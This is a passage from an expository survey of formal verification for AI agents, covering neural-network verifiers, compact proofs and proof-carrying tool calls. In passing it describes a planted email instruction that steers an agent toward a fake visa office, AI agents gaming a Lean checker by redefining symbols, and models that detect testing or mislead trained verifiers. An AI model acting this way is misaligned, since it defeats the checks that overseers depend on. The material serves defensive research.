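The programs verified so far encrypt messages, compile code or manage memory. An agent like the purchasing agent also has to read emails from suppliers, take amounts from scanned invoices, notice when a price looks wrong and decide whom to ask about it. Nobody has written an ordinary program that does these things as well as a neural network.

Ordinary software, often called a scaffold, always surrounds the network, passing it information and carrying out its requests. The scaffold holds the bank account password, writes the log, enforces spending limits and sends messages. Developers can specify and verify all of these tasks. The network only makes requests, which the scaffold can refuse.

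CompCert contains a small version of this arrangement. One of its tasks is register allocation, which means choosing which values to keep in the processor's few fastest storage places. Finding good choices takes clever searching. CompCert's developers verified a validator that checks each result, rather than the search itself, and the compiler uses a result only if it passes. The search can therefore be arbitrarily complicated, and a bad choice can at most make compilation fail. A neural network could replace the search without changing the theorem.

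That works because the validator can detect every bad allocation. Some of the purchasing agent's decisions can be checked in the same way. A program can confirm that an invoice matches an order and a delivery record, and that the bank account is the one listed for the supplier in the company's register. If a forged invoice names a new account, the scaffold can refuse the payment even if the network has accepted the invoice. But the supplier may really have changed banks. Someone then has to judge whether the email announcing the change is genuine, and no validator can detect a wrong judgment.

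*PerMIT* (2026) applies the idea to an agent's long-term memory, where an attacker might plant false instructions for later use. Its Lean proofs assume nothing about the agent's strategy, so they hold for any language model. One theorem, a form of non-interference, shows that under stated conditions the agent's operations and replies are the same in two runs where attackers act differently. The checked proofs cover only a single user, not the version of the system in which several users share what they trust.

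### The two rules in the purchasing agent

The ledger rule and the reporting rule both concern the scaffold, so a developer can try to prove them for any network whatever. Suppose that in each step the scaffold does three things in this order:

1. It reports each ledger entry that it wrote in the previous step.
2. It reads the bank's messages and writes an entry for each confirmed payment.
3. It asks the network for a request, and carries it out if the company's limits allow.

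The proof for the ledger rule is short. The scaffold copies the invoice number and the amount from an entry into a fixed form, and the network writes neither, so every report has a matching entry from an earlier step. If the scaffold read the bank's messages first and reported them at once, the entry and the report would occur in the same step, and the proof would fail because the rule requires the entry to come first.

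The reporting rule can conflict with the ledger rule. It requires a report within k steps of each payment, but the ledger rule forbids a report until the bank has confirmed the payment. If k is 10 and the bank takes 12 steps to confirm, the agent must break one of the rules at the tenth step. If the bank rejects the payment, no confirmation arrives, so the agent can't obey both rules however large k is. Each rule looks sensible on its own, but trying to prove that the agent obeys both would reveal the conflict before any money moved.

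One repair is to assume that the bank confirms every payment within d steps. A report then follows at most d + 1 steps after the payment, so the rule holds if d + 1 ≤ k. But this assumption becomes part of the environment model, and the proof no longer guarantees anything if the bank takes longer. A better repair is to change the rule so that, within k steps of each payment, the agent must send either a report or a notice that the payment is still unconfirmed.

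To satisfy the new rule, the scaffold gives each payment a countdown that starts at k and falls by one in every later step. If a countdown reaches zero and no report has gone out, the scaffold sends the notice before it calls the network again. No countdown can pass zero without a message, so the rule holds however slow the bank is. The notice must be allowed only when the ledger contains no entry for the payment, because otherwise a scaffold could comply by sending nothing but notices.

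The proof's guarantee is in steps, not minutes. If the scaffold waits for a network that never replies, no further step takes place, so the manager hears nothing even though the rule hasn't been broken. The developer can set a time limit on the network's replies, but a guarantee in minutes also needs assumptions about the computer's clock and workload.

With these repairs, reports on the fixed form include every real payment and no false ones, whatever the network outputs. If the network may also write freely to the manager, it can still send an email that claims a payment it never made, because the ledger rule doesn't apply to emails. The company could forbid such messages and lose the agent's explanations, or allow them but label them as unverified. The network also still chooses which of the permitted invoices to pay, so it can make a foolish payment, report it honestly, and satisfy both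 rules.

### Turning a network into code

Tegmark and Omohundro hope to move the judgement into code as well by having AI extract the algorithms a trained network has learned. Nobody would have to trust the extraction, since the extracted code would need its own proof.

So far, researchers have extracted only small algorithms. In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues trained small networks on 62 simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers. Their method simplifies each trained network, looks for a pattern of whole numbers or yes-or-no values in its internal states, and searches for a formula that describes how those values change. It produced a correct Python program for 32 tasks. GPT-4, asked to write the programs directly, solved 30 but failed 13 that the method solved. The method doesn't rely on examples of human code, so it could in principle find algorithms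 that no person has written down.

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a slightly larger network by hand. It had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It treated the numbers as rotations and combined their sines and cosines. A programmer could write this function in one line, and all of these successes concern tasks for which people already knew a short program. The proposal needs the method to work on tasks where people have failed to write one, with language and vision as the main examples.

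Such a program may have no short form. Most functions have none. There are 2^1,000,000 ways to fill in a table of a million yes-or-no answers, but fewer than 2^999,000 programs shorter than 999,000 bits, so fewer than one table in 2^1,000 has a program more than 0.1% shorter than the table. Language is far more regular than a random table, or nobody could learn it, but much of it consists of separate facts. For example, a reader can't work out from a general rule that "net 30" on an invoice means payment is due in thirty days.

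Length alone doesn't rule out a proof. A program can keep such facts in a database, and a proof that it looks them up correctly is as short for a billion entries as for a thousand. An agent built this way would also have an explicit list of beliefs, so a developer could prove that it satisfies the belief rule, but not that the entries are true.

Skills are a harder case than facts. To read a scanned invoice, an agent has to turn millions of coloured dots into a supplier, a date and an amount. Programmers tried for decades to write rules for tasks like this, but neural networks did better. AI might still find a good program where people did not. But code extracted from a neural network would still need a specification, and nobody has a formal statement of which patterns of dots count as a handwritten 7. Without one, the developer could prove that the code never crashes, or that it reproduces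 the network's answers, including its mistakes, but not that it reads the digits correctly.

A company can avoid the problem for invoices by accepting only electronic ones with a fixed field for each item. An ordinary verified program can read those, but the agent could no longer handle suppliers who send a photograph of a receipt.

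## Proving things about a neural network directly

Nobody can specify which patterns of pixels count as a handwritten 7, but a developer can still prove things about a network that reads handwritten digits. For example, the developer can choose a scan that a person has labelled as a 7 and that the network reads correctly, then try to prove that the network will still read it as a 7 if each pixel's brightness changes by up to 1/255 of the full range. Stating this claim requires only the scan, its label and the maximum change in brightness.

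A neural network is a function f that turns one list of numbers into another, and most theorems about networks have the form "for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) is in a set Y." Here, X contains all the slightly altered scans, and Y contains all outputs in which 7 has the highest score. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) calls this property local robustness and describes it as the most widely studied. Like the solver z3, a program called a verifier looks for a counterexample, in this case an input in X whose output falls outside Y. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the theorem for every input in X, whereas a cryptographic proof that a network was run covers only a single run.

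### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks alternate between two kinds of step. Linear steps multiply numbers by fixed weights and add them up, and a function called ReLU replaces every negative number with 0. Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

If x is positive, the first term is x and the second is 0. If x is negative, the first term is 0 and the second is −x. The output is therefore the absolute value of x, and it never exceeds 1. Suppose a verifier has to prove this upper bound.

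The simplest method carries a range of possible values through each step. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives a number between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is true but too loose. For y to reach 2, x would have to be 1 and −1 at once, but the method doesn't track that both terms come from the same x.

Splitting the range at x = 0 solves the problem. If x lies between 0 and 1, the second term is 0 and y is at most 1. If x lies between −1 and 0, the first term is 0 and y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the claim holds.

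A verifier can also avoid the split by keeping x in its formulas. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between x/2 and x/2 + 1/2, and ReLU(−x) lies between −x/2 and −x/2 + 1/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels, which leaves y between 0 and 1. Carrying ranges or formulas like these through a network's layers is called bound propagation. The CROWN method uses straight-line bounds of this kind.

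Straight-line bounds are sometimes too loose to prove a true property. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x) and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the bounds above show only that it lies between −1/2 and 1/2, and no other straight lines give a tighter range. Splitting the range of x at 0 proves that the result is 0, because both neurons output 0 when x is negative and x otherwise.

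Branch-and-bound combines the two techniques. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole input set. If they are too loose to prove the claim, it picks a neuron whose input could have either sign, splits the problem into two cases and computes tighter bounds for each. It drops the cases in which the bounds prove the claim and keeps splitting the others until it has proved the claim in every case, found a counterexample or run out of time.

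Each split can double the number of cases, so n such neurons can require up to 2^n cases, or about a trillion for n = 40. The verifier usually cannot handle the neurons one at a time, because later layers mix their outputs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin cite a proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, because any puzzle made of true-or-false clauses can be turned into a network. No known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. As *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes, verifiers for large networks therefore usually use methods that never prove a false claim but may fail to prove a true one.

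### What verifiers can handle

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that 13 tools attempted 3,373 claims in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds and branch-and-bound on graphics processors. It settled 94% of the claims, proving 1,982 and refuting 1,182.

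| Task | Parameters in the network | Claim | Time limit | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | about 4,000 | every point in a box around a sentence gets the same label | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | advice to turn obeys one of ten rules | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Labelling images with a small transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | same label if pixels change by up to 1/255 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
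| Labelling images in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | same label after small pixel changes | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Labelling photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | same label after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The difficulty of verifying a claim depends more on how many neurons have an undecided sign than on how many parameters the network has. VGG-16, the largest network, was not the hardest to verify, because some of its claims let only one pixel change, which leaves few neurons undecided. The middle rows also understate what verifiers can do on typical images, because the benchmarks' creators removed images that a simple method could already verify.

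Language models are much larger than any of these networks. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the small image transformers. Memory is already a constraint at far smaller sizes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed about 27 gigabytes to verify a network with a single hidden layer whose weights took up 4 gigabytes. Dividing the work between two processors halved the memory each one needed. But to divide the work in deeper networks, they had to use plain ranges for some of the inner layers. The resulting bounds differed from the originals by about 2.5 in a four-layer network and by about 750 in a six-layer one.

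Anyone who relies on these results also has to trust the verifier. The organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools for at least one incorrect or unsupported answer. They penalised the winner for one. Another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 claims about the image transformers. The benchmark can't be used to confirm this, because its creators had filtered out images with known counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "proved" would also appear to be right every time.

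Certificates could remove this need for trust. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, built a certificate checker in a proof assistant and proved it sound. It relies on Farkas' lemma, which also underlies the certificates for linear inequalities in Philipp's system. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs in the competition as a longer-term goal. Stating the whole theorem in a proof assistant is harder still. Daggitt (2026) warns that merely writing down the network may crash the proof assistant, since even small networks can have tens of millions of parameters.

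Rounding causes a further problem. Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer that runs it rounds every result. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that existing techniques can't certify that the software itself is free of faults. Its benchmark accounts for rounding, but only includes networks with at most 170,000 parameters.

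### Transformers and generated text

Language models are transformers, which use a component called attention to set how much each word draws on the others. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) explains that attention is hard to verify because it multiplies numbers that both depend on the input, then applies another curved function called softmax. For example, if a lies between −1 and 1, then a × a lies between 0 and 1, but a verifier that treats the two factors as unrelated gets a range from −1 to 1. Splitting is also less effective than with ReLU, because a product is still curved after any number of splits, while a single split turns ReLU into two straight lines.

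The image transformers in the competition were built to be easy to verify. They have only two or three layers, and their creators replaced one standard component with a simpler one. They label about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 claims unsettled.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) applies verification to classifiers that filter harmful prompts, including one based on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It represents harmful prompts as regions of points and checks whether the classifier catches every point in a region. For the GPT-2 and Llama classifiers, the box-shaped regions it tested contained points that the classifier would let through. Some of these points may not correspond to any real text, because the method found them without constructing prompts. A weaker, probabilistic analysis found that the Llama classifier caught 80% of the modelled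 distribution of harmful prompts.

Researchers can also fix the prompt and study what the model may write in response. *Veriphi* (2026) describes a tool called BEAVER that explores possible outputs systematically. It handles rules that, once broken, stay broken whatever the model writes next, such as "the email contains no account number except the supplier's". The search can therefore abandon a draft as soon as another account number appears. If such a search found that compliant emails had a total probability of 0.90 and rule-breaking ones 0.03, the true chance of compliance would lie between 0.90 and 0.97. This would be a guarantee about a real language model, but only for one prompt.

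### Shortening a proof by understanding the network

Verifiers like α,β-CROWN work from a network's structure and weights, without using any explanation of what the network has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether such an explanation makes proofs shorter. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They then proved lower bounds on accuracy over all 64^4 possible inputs (about 17 million), not just those near one example.

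The longest proof runs the network on every input. It takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy, which averages 99.92%. To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues worked out how the networks solve the task. The network copies the number that receives the most attention, and raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. If the list contains 63 and 58, 63 gets about 480 times as much attention as 58.

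One of their proofs uses only the general structure of attention and the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters. Because attention takes a weighted average, a mixture of two smaller numbers can't distort the network's output more than the worse of them would alone, so the proof only needs to check lists with at most three different numbers. This takes about 2^25 operations, four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%. The bound is below the true accuracy because the proof counts a list as an error whenever one of the simpler lists related to it fails.

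Shorter proofs must use more of the explanation of how the network works. Since attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, a proof can group together all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst about them. A proof of this kind that takes about 2^21 operations guarantees 70% accuracy. Without a technique that separates a quantity's average from its variation, a proof of the same length guarantees only 35%, and some cruder versions guarantee almost nothing. A 70% guarantee is weak for a network that is almost always right, and it would be useless for a safety property that must never fail.

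Most of the lost accuracy comes from what the explanation leaves out. The size of the numbers accounts for one dominant pattern in the attention weights, about 620 times stronger than the next. The rest looks like noise and hardly affects the network, but a proof must still account for it. Without information about how these leftover errors combine, the proof must cover the worst possible combination. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention weights separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

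A million errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 1,000. If nobody can prove that the signs are mixed, a proof has to allow for a total of 1,000,000, and further layers can widen the gap between the typical total and the provable one. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small. If so, better interpretability would not make proofs about large networks short.

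Later work has used proofs to test explanations of how a network works. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses compact proofs to grade these explanations, since an accurate explanation should give a tight bound and a simple one should give a short proof. An auditor could apply this test to an explanation from an untrusted developer, because an invented explanation should not help the proof. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies proofs to real language models, including GPT-2 (124 million parameters). It takes findings about a model's internals on a single input, such as which word an attention component weights most heavily, and certifies that they hold for a limited set of inputs around it. The accuracy bounds for the small transformers, by contrast, cover every possible input.

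### Estimates instead of proofs

ARC, which funded the work on compact proofs, also studies heuristic arguments, which replace worst-case bounds with estimates. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* sets out the basic rule, which is to treat quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Suppose x is a random number between −1 and 1. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each average 1/4, so the first estimate for the average of their product is 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16. Someone then points out that one of the two is always 0, and the estimate drops to 0. Applied to a million leftover errors, the rule gives a total of about 1,000 instead of the worst-case 1,000,000. Gross and colleagues suggest using this kind of estimate to get around their problem.

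ARC has made the idea work for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates the average output of simple, wide networks with random weights without running them on sample inputs. The method is substantially more efficient than sampling, both in theory and in experiments. This could matter most for rare events. If an agent sends a false report once in a billion messages, testers would need billions of samples to measure the rate, but a calculation from the weights might estimate it without them. ARC researchers conjecture that a method based on a network's structure can match or beat any other estimation method, but nobody has proved this.

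Random weights are a favourable case, however. Training creates connections between a network's parts, and an estimate that misses an important one can be badly wrong. Suppose a false report requires 20 internal signals to be on at once, and each is on half the time. The chance of a false report is about one in a million if the signals are independent, but one in two if a single hidden feature controls them all.

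This is a particular problem when the argument comes from an untrusted system. A valid proof stays valid whatever it leaves out, but a heuristic estimate can change when someone points out another connection. A dishonest developer could mention every connection that lowers the estimated risk and omit the one that raises it. The estimate is also an average over some expected range of inputs, and an attacker can choose inputs outside that range.

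### From robustness to honesty

The competition's benchmark most relevant to honesty tests whether a network recognises the question "Are you a robot?" Ladner and colleagues note that EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when asked, so a chatbot has to recognise the question in all its forms. An existing language network turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which the small network under test classifies. For each question, the benchmark uses generated misspellings and rewordings, and defines the smallest box that contains all their lists of numbers. The small network had to recognise every point in the box as the question.

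α,β-CROWN proved the small network correct throughout 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found a failure in each of the other 662. Some of the boxes came from a similar set of medical questions. The 418 proofs leave large gaps. They don't cover the language network that produces the numbers, a new rewording may fall outside the box, and a chatbot that recognises the question may still lie in reply. In the other 662 boxes, the point where the small network fails may not correspond to any sentence.

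A theorem about an honest language model would have to cover every message someone might send the model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10^500 possible messages of 100 tokens, so it is impossible to check every input, as one can with four small numbers. There is also no good way to describe a smaller set of messages, such as all the ways of asking whether invoice 17 has been paid. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that researchers have not yet developed adequate mathematical models of the space of tokens and of changes in meaning.

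The output is just as hard to specify. A verifier can compare the score for 7 with the score for 1, but whether an email claims that a payment went through depends on what its words mean. A second network could judge the meaning, and one of the competition's benchmarks already uses a similar setup. One network draws a car at a given distance, another estimates the distance from the picture, and the estimate must match the given distance. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the benchmark's 21 claims. But each proof shows only that the two networks agree, not that the picture is right. Likewise, if the second network judged honesty, the theorem would be about that network's judgments, including its mistaken ones.

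Researchers have not agreed on a signal inside the network that represents belief, and eliciting latent knowledge is still an open problem. If they did agree on one, the belief rule could at least be stated as a theorem, because a verifier can treat an internal signal as another output.

Non-interference, here the rule "give every reader the same report", can be specified without defining what a network believes. Checking it requires comparing several runs of the same network, and Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's new specification language can express such comparisons. If the reader's identity is a separate input to a small network, a verifier can try every value of it. But a language model can infer who is reading, or whether it is being tested, from any detail of the text. The specification would have to list all pairs of texts that differ only in what they reveal about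 the reader or the test, and nobody knows how to do that.

### Whether larger networks will become provable

Verification has become much faster. Checking each claim about aircraft collisions originally took between seconds and days, and some checks never finished, but several tools now settle all 186 claims within about two minutes each. AI is also starting to write the verifiers. Claude Code wrote most of Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, in two months. Vibecheck settled 3,108 claims, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and received no penalties. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* predicts that verifying individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

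Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, for example by penalising loose bounds, but this lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks that label small pictures in ten categories, a task on which ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy. A network trained to withstand changes of 2/255 per pixel labelled 84% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66% of the pictures. For changes of 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%. Making the first network wider raised its accuracy by two percentage points but lowered the proved share to 60%, partly because the verifier ran out of time twice as often.

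A theoretical result supports this approach. For any network, some other network behaves almost identically and is easy to verify with plain ranges. But *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) cautions that the construction is probably exponential in size. Better AI provers can find short proofs that people have missed, but if the leftover errors in a large network have no short explanation, there may be no short proof to find. A faster verifier also doesn't supply the missing definitions of meaning and belief.

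Direct proofs are therefore most useful now for small networks with narrow jobs. The purchasing agent could read the digits on scanned invoices with a small network, trained so that a verifier can prove its readings don't change when the brightness changes slightly. Each new scan would need its own proof, since a proof covers only slight variations of one image. The proof also wouldn't show that the reading was correct, so the scaffold would still need to compare the amount with the original order.

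## Proofs attached to single actions and answers

A company that can't prove much about its agent's neural network can still require a proof for each of the network's requests before carrying it out. The network stays unverified, and each proof concerns a single payment, message or answer, so nobody has to describe in advance all the texts the network might receive.

### A contract for a travel agent

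Ciliberto and colleagues develop this arrangement for tool calls, meaning an agent's requests to use tools. In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family can't inspect the agency's agent, which may favour hotels that pay the agency a commission. The two sides therefore sign a contract in a formal language. It contains:

- clauses that must hold at every moment: commitments, including fees, never exceed 2,000 euros, the passport goes only to the designated consulate, and every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10;
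- a goal: confirmed bookings for all three nights and a granted visa;
- a list of tools: rating a hotel, booking it, downloading mail, sending the passport and collecting payment;
- an ending: the agency receives 300 euros held in escrow once its agent proves the goal, and the family gets the money back if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass.

The parties also agree on a description of each tool. The description must list every state the system could be in during a call, but it may also include states that never occur. For example, the description of a payment allows the list of commitments to gain an entry or stay the same, because a call can fail.

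The agency's agent works inside the Airlock, a sealed environment that holds the passport and the escrow and carries out every call:

1. The Airlock publishes the part of the current state that the agent may see.
2. The agent requests a call and supplies a proof.
3. The Airlock forms the obligation from the clauses, the tool's description and what the agent can see.
4. A proof checker, here Lean's kernel, compares the proof with the obligation.
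5. If the proof is valid, the Airlock runs the call and records the result. If not, nothing runs, and the agent receives the reason and can try again.

Let C(s) mean that state s satisfies the clauses, and let D(i, s, s′) mean that a call with input i, starting in s, may pass through s′. If the agent sees v, the obligation is:

for every active state s that looks like v and satisfies C(s), some s′ satisfies D(i, s, s′), and every such s′ satisfies C(s′)

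Without the requirement that some s′ exists, an agent could make a call whose effects nobody had described. If a tool's description allowed no states for some input, the claim that all allowed states satisfy the clauses would be trivially true.

The Airlock writes the obligation in the kernel's language, because a submitter may be able to change the notation that gives ordinary Lean text its meaning. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a Lean submission system in which AI agents exploited this. Redefining a symbol can turn a hard statement into "True", which is trivial to prove.

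### Spending 2,000 euros

When the agent can see that b euros are already committed, the obligation for a booking of up to q euros is b + q ≤ 2,000. Suppose the agent has committed 900 euros to the Hotel Aurora. A further booking of 1,200 euros would bring the total to 2,100, so the obligation is false and has no valid proof. The booking cannot run, whatever reasons the agent gives for it. A booking of 1,000 euros would instead bring the total to 1,900, and Lean's automation can prove that obligation at once.

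The total includes money as soon as the agent commits it, before the hotel charges it. The Airlock records the maximum price before asking the payment provider to issue an instruction with that limit. If the Airlock waited for receipts, the agent could commit another 1,200 euros before the first 900 were added to the total.

An agent with less information can prove less about its actions. If it knew only that between 800 and 1,000 euros of the 2,000-euro budget were committed, it could still prove that a 1,000-euro booking would fit, because the total would be at most 2,000 euros. It couldn't prove this for a 1,050-euro booking, even though that booking would fit with 900 euros committed.

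The state may also change while the agent looks for a proof. During that time, the Airlock repeatedly runs a control step, which waits, corrects a problem or closes the contract. Each request specifies how many control steps may run before the call, and its proof must cover every change those steps allow.

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate control with an agent that runs jobs on rented computers. Suppose the budget is 100 euros, the bill is 80 euros so far, the jobs cost up to 2 euros a minute, and stopping them takes up to 5 minutes. The clause reserves enough money for the shutdown, which could bring the bill to 80 + 2 × 5 = 90 euros, within the budget. The shutdown can start up to 5 minutes later, since the bill would then reach at most 80 + 2 × (5 + 5) = 100 euros. If the agent asks for more jobs that would raise the rate to 5 euros a minute, it will find no proof, because the bill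 could reach 80 + 5 × 5 = 105 euros.

### Appointed experts

No formula determines whether a hotel suits a family, so the parties appoint an expert when they sign the contract. In this case the expert is a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, which rates hotels from photographs and reviews. The contract treats the model's recorded verdict as the truth.

In the example session, the agency's agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays a commission, but it has no proof because the hotel has no recorded rating. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, and a second request returns the same recorded 5. It then chooses the Aurora, which gets an 8. Later, an instruction planted in an email leads the agent to try to send the passport to a fake visa office, and the Airlock blocks this because the address isn't the consulate's. The clauses hold even though the Airlock detects neither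 the commission nor the trick.

The proof for the Aurora shows that the expert rated it at least 7, not that it is a good hotel. As Ciliberto and colleagues note, someone could write a hotel's description to win a high rating. They suggest testing proposed experts on adversarial examples and limiting repeated attempts. A company could also appoint an expert to judge whether its purchasing agent's messages are misleading, and allow only messages that pass.

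### The guarantee and its assumptions

The central theorem states that the clauses hold at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, for any agent and any sequence of requests. The proof is by induction. The contract starts in a state that satisfies the clauses, and every call or control step that begins in such a state stays within the clauses throughout. This requires that:

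- the proof checker accepts only true obligations;
- each tool's description covers everything that can happen during a call, including changes that the tool doesn't cause;
- the steps that start and control the contract preserve the clauses, which someone proves once beforehand;
- the Airlock runs as designed and executes exactly the call that the proof was about;
- the agent has no other way to act on what the contract protects.

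These assumptions concern the Airlock's records, not the agent's intentions. Extending the guarantee from the records to the world requires further conditions on how well the records and clauses match the world.

Much depends on the last assumption. If the agent also had its own payment card, the tool descriptions would have to include every purchase it could make with the card, and taking the card away is easier than accounting for it in the proofs. Some of those purchases would exceed the budget, and the agent could make them during any call, so no call would have a proof and the agent could do nothing useful.

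The theorem doesn't guarantee that the trip will be booked. An agent that finds no proofs makes no calls, and the Airlock eventually starts the refund. Ciliberto and colleagues have published a Lean version of their definitions and theorems, but they have not yet tested whether people can write contracts that capture what they want, or whether agents can find proofs in time and at a reasonable cost. They propose that such tests count completed tasks and rejected calls as well as violations, since a system that refuses everything would look perfectly safe if only violations were counted.

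### Policy engines and solvers

Most existing safeguards of this kind are policy engines, programs that use fixed rules to decide whether to allow an action. An engine for the travel budget might cap each of the three nights at 600 euros, which keeps the total to 1,800. But it would reject a first night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, even though the total of 1,900 is within budget. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, given the tool descriptions and what the agent can see, any rule that is always safe permits only calls whose obligations hold. A proof requirement therefore allows every call that a safe rule would allow, provided the agent can find the proof.

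Proofs have little advantage for a budget, because a policy engine can add q to b and compare the sum with 2,000 without a proof from the agent. They matter more when no program can decide every case. A policy engine must then reject some safe calls, while the Airlock can accept each one that comes with a valid proof. It is unclear whether companies have many rules like that, since most of the examples so far concern sums, lists of approved recipients and recorded ratings.

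In *Return of the Theorem* (2026), the programming-language designer Erik Meijer proposes keeping the rules simple and using a solver to check an agent's plans against them. His example is a car dealer's chatbot that a customer persuaded to sell a car for one dollar. In his design, the agent writes its whole plan as a small program before acting. The plan and the business rules each define a set of possible sales, and the plan may run only if the rules permit every sale in its set. A solver such as z3 searches for a counterexample, which here would be a sale below the minimum price. The same method can check whether information typed on a keyboard could reach the web.

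Meijer prefers this to Lean because the solver needs no help, and he thinks anyone who understands database queries can read the rules. But the rules must be ones a solver can handle, and the company has to either trust the solver when it reports no counterexample or demand a certificate, as Philipp did. Because the check comes before the plan starts, the plan also has to cover every result its steps might return, whereas the Airlock's agent can wait for each result before choosing the next call.

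### Proved answers in mathematics

Attaching a proof to an answer is most straightforward in mathematics, because the question is already a statement that people know how to write formally. If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the stated theorem is settled.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an internal version of its Astra model. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. Scientific American reported that experts thought two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although OpenAI had said that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. A Lean proof can't settle who first had an idea, because it establishes only that the theorem is true.

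On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counts 162 manuscripts verified in Lean, while Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results are formalised. The two figures roughly agree if each family has one main result, since 42% of 372 is about 156.

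According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. A kernel catches a sign error that breaks a proof, but it doesn't check citations. Free Press Journal notes that OpenAI warned that some of the results without formal proofs could contain issues. A mathematician checking a formalised result can start with the statement and its definitions, but someone has to check every step of the others.

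### Models that learn to prove their answers

A simple program can also check answers to some questions outside pure mathematics, if it gets a little help. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues trained neural networks to provide that help. A self-proving model gives an answer and then tries to prove to a fixed verification program that the answer is correct. The program must be sound, meaning that it accepts a wrong answer with at most a very small probability, no matter which model supplies it.

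Their test task was to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. For 30 and 42 the answer is 6, and the model also supplies two multipliers, 3 and −2. The verifier makes two checks:

- 6 divides both 30 and 42;
- 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6.

The second check rules out a larger divisor. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 also divides 3 × 30 − 2 × 42, which is 6, so it can't be greater than 6. An answer of 3 would pass the first check, but no multipliers could make it pass the second, because every sum of multiples of 30 and 42 is a multiple of 6.

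A small transformer trained only to give answers was almost always right but offered no evidence. After it was trained on examples of successful proofs, the verifier accepted its proofs on about 60% of inputs. Further training that rewarded accepted proofs raised this to about 78%. Training on proofs that also included the intermediate steps of the calculation gave the best result, 96%. These rates are averages over typical inputs, but the protection against wrong answers covers every input. An answer may still be right even if the verifier rejects its proof.

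The method also allows interactive proofs, which are conversations of several rounds. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two pens have different colours. Your friend hides the pens, swaps them or not at random, then shows them to you again and asks whether they have changed places. If the pens were identical, you could only guess, and you would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. So 20 correct answers in a row would convince your friend, who still can't see the colours.

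Checking a proof of an answer requires a sound verifier for the task, and most questions people ask language models don't have one. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day studied verifiers that are trained networks, which extends the approach to tasks such as judging whether a program is correct. But a trained verifier isn't guaranteed to be sound, so a capable prover may learn to persuade it of something false.

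### Proofs that a computation took place

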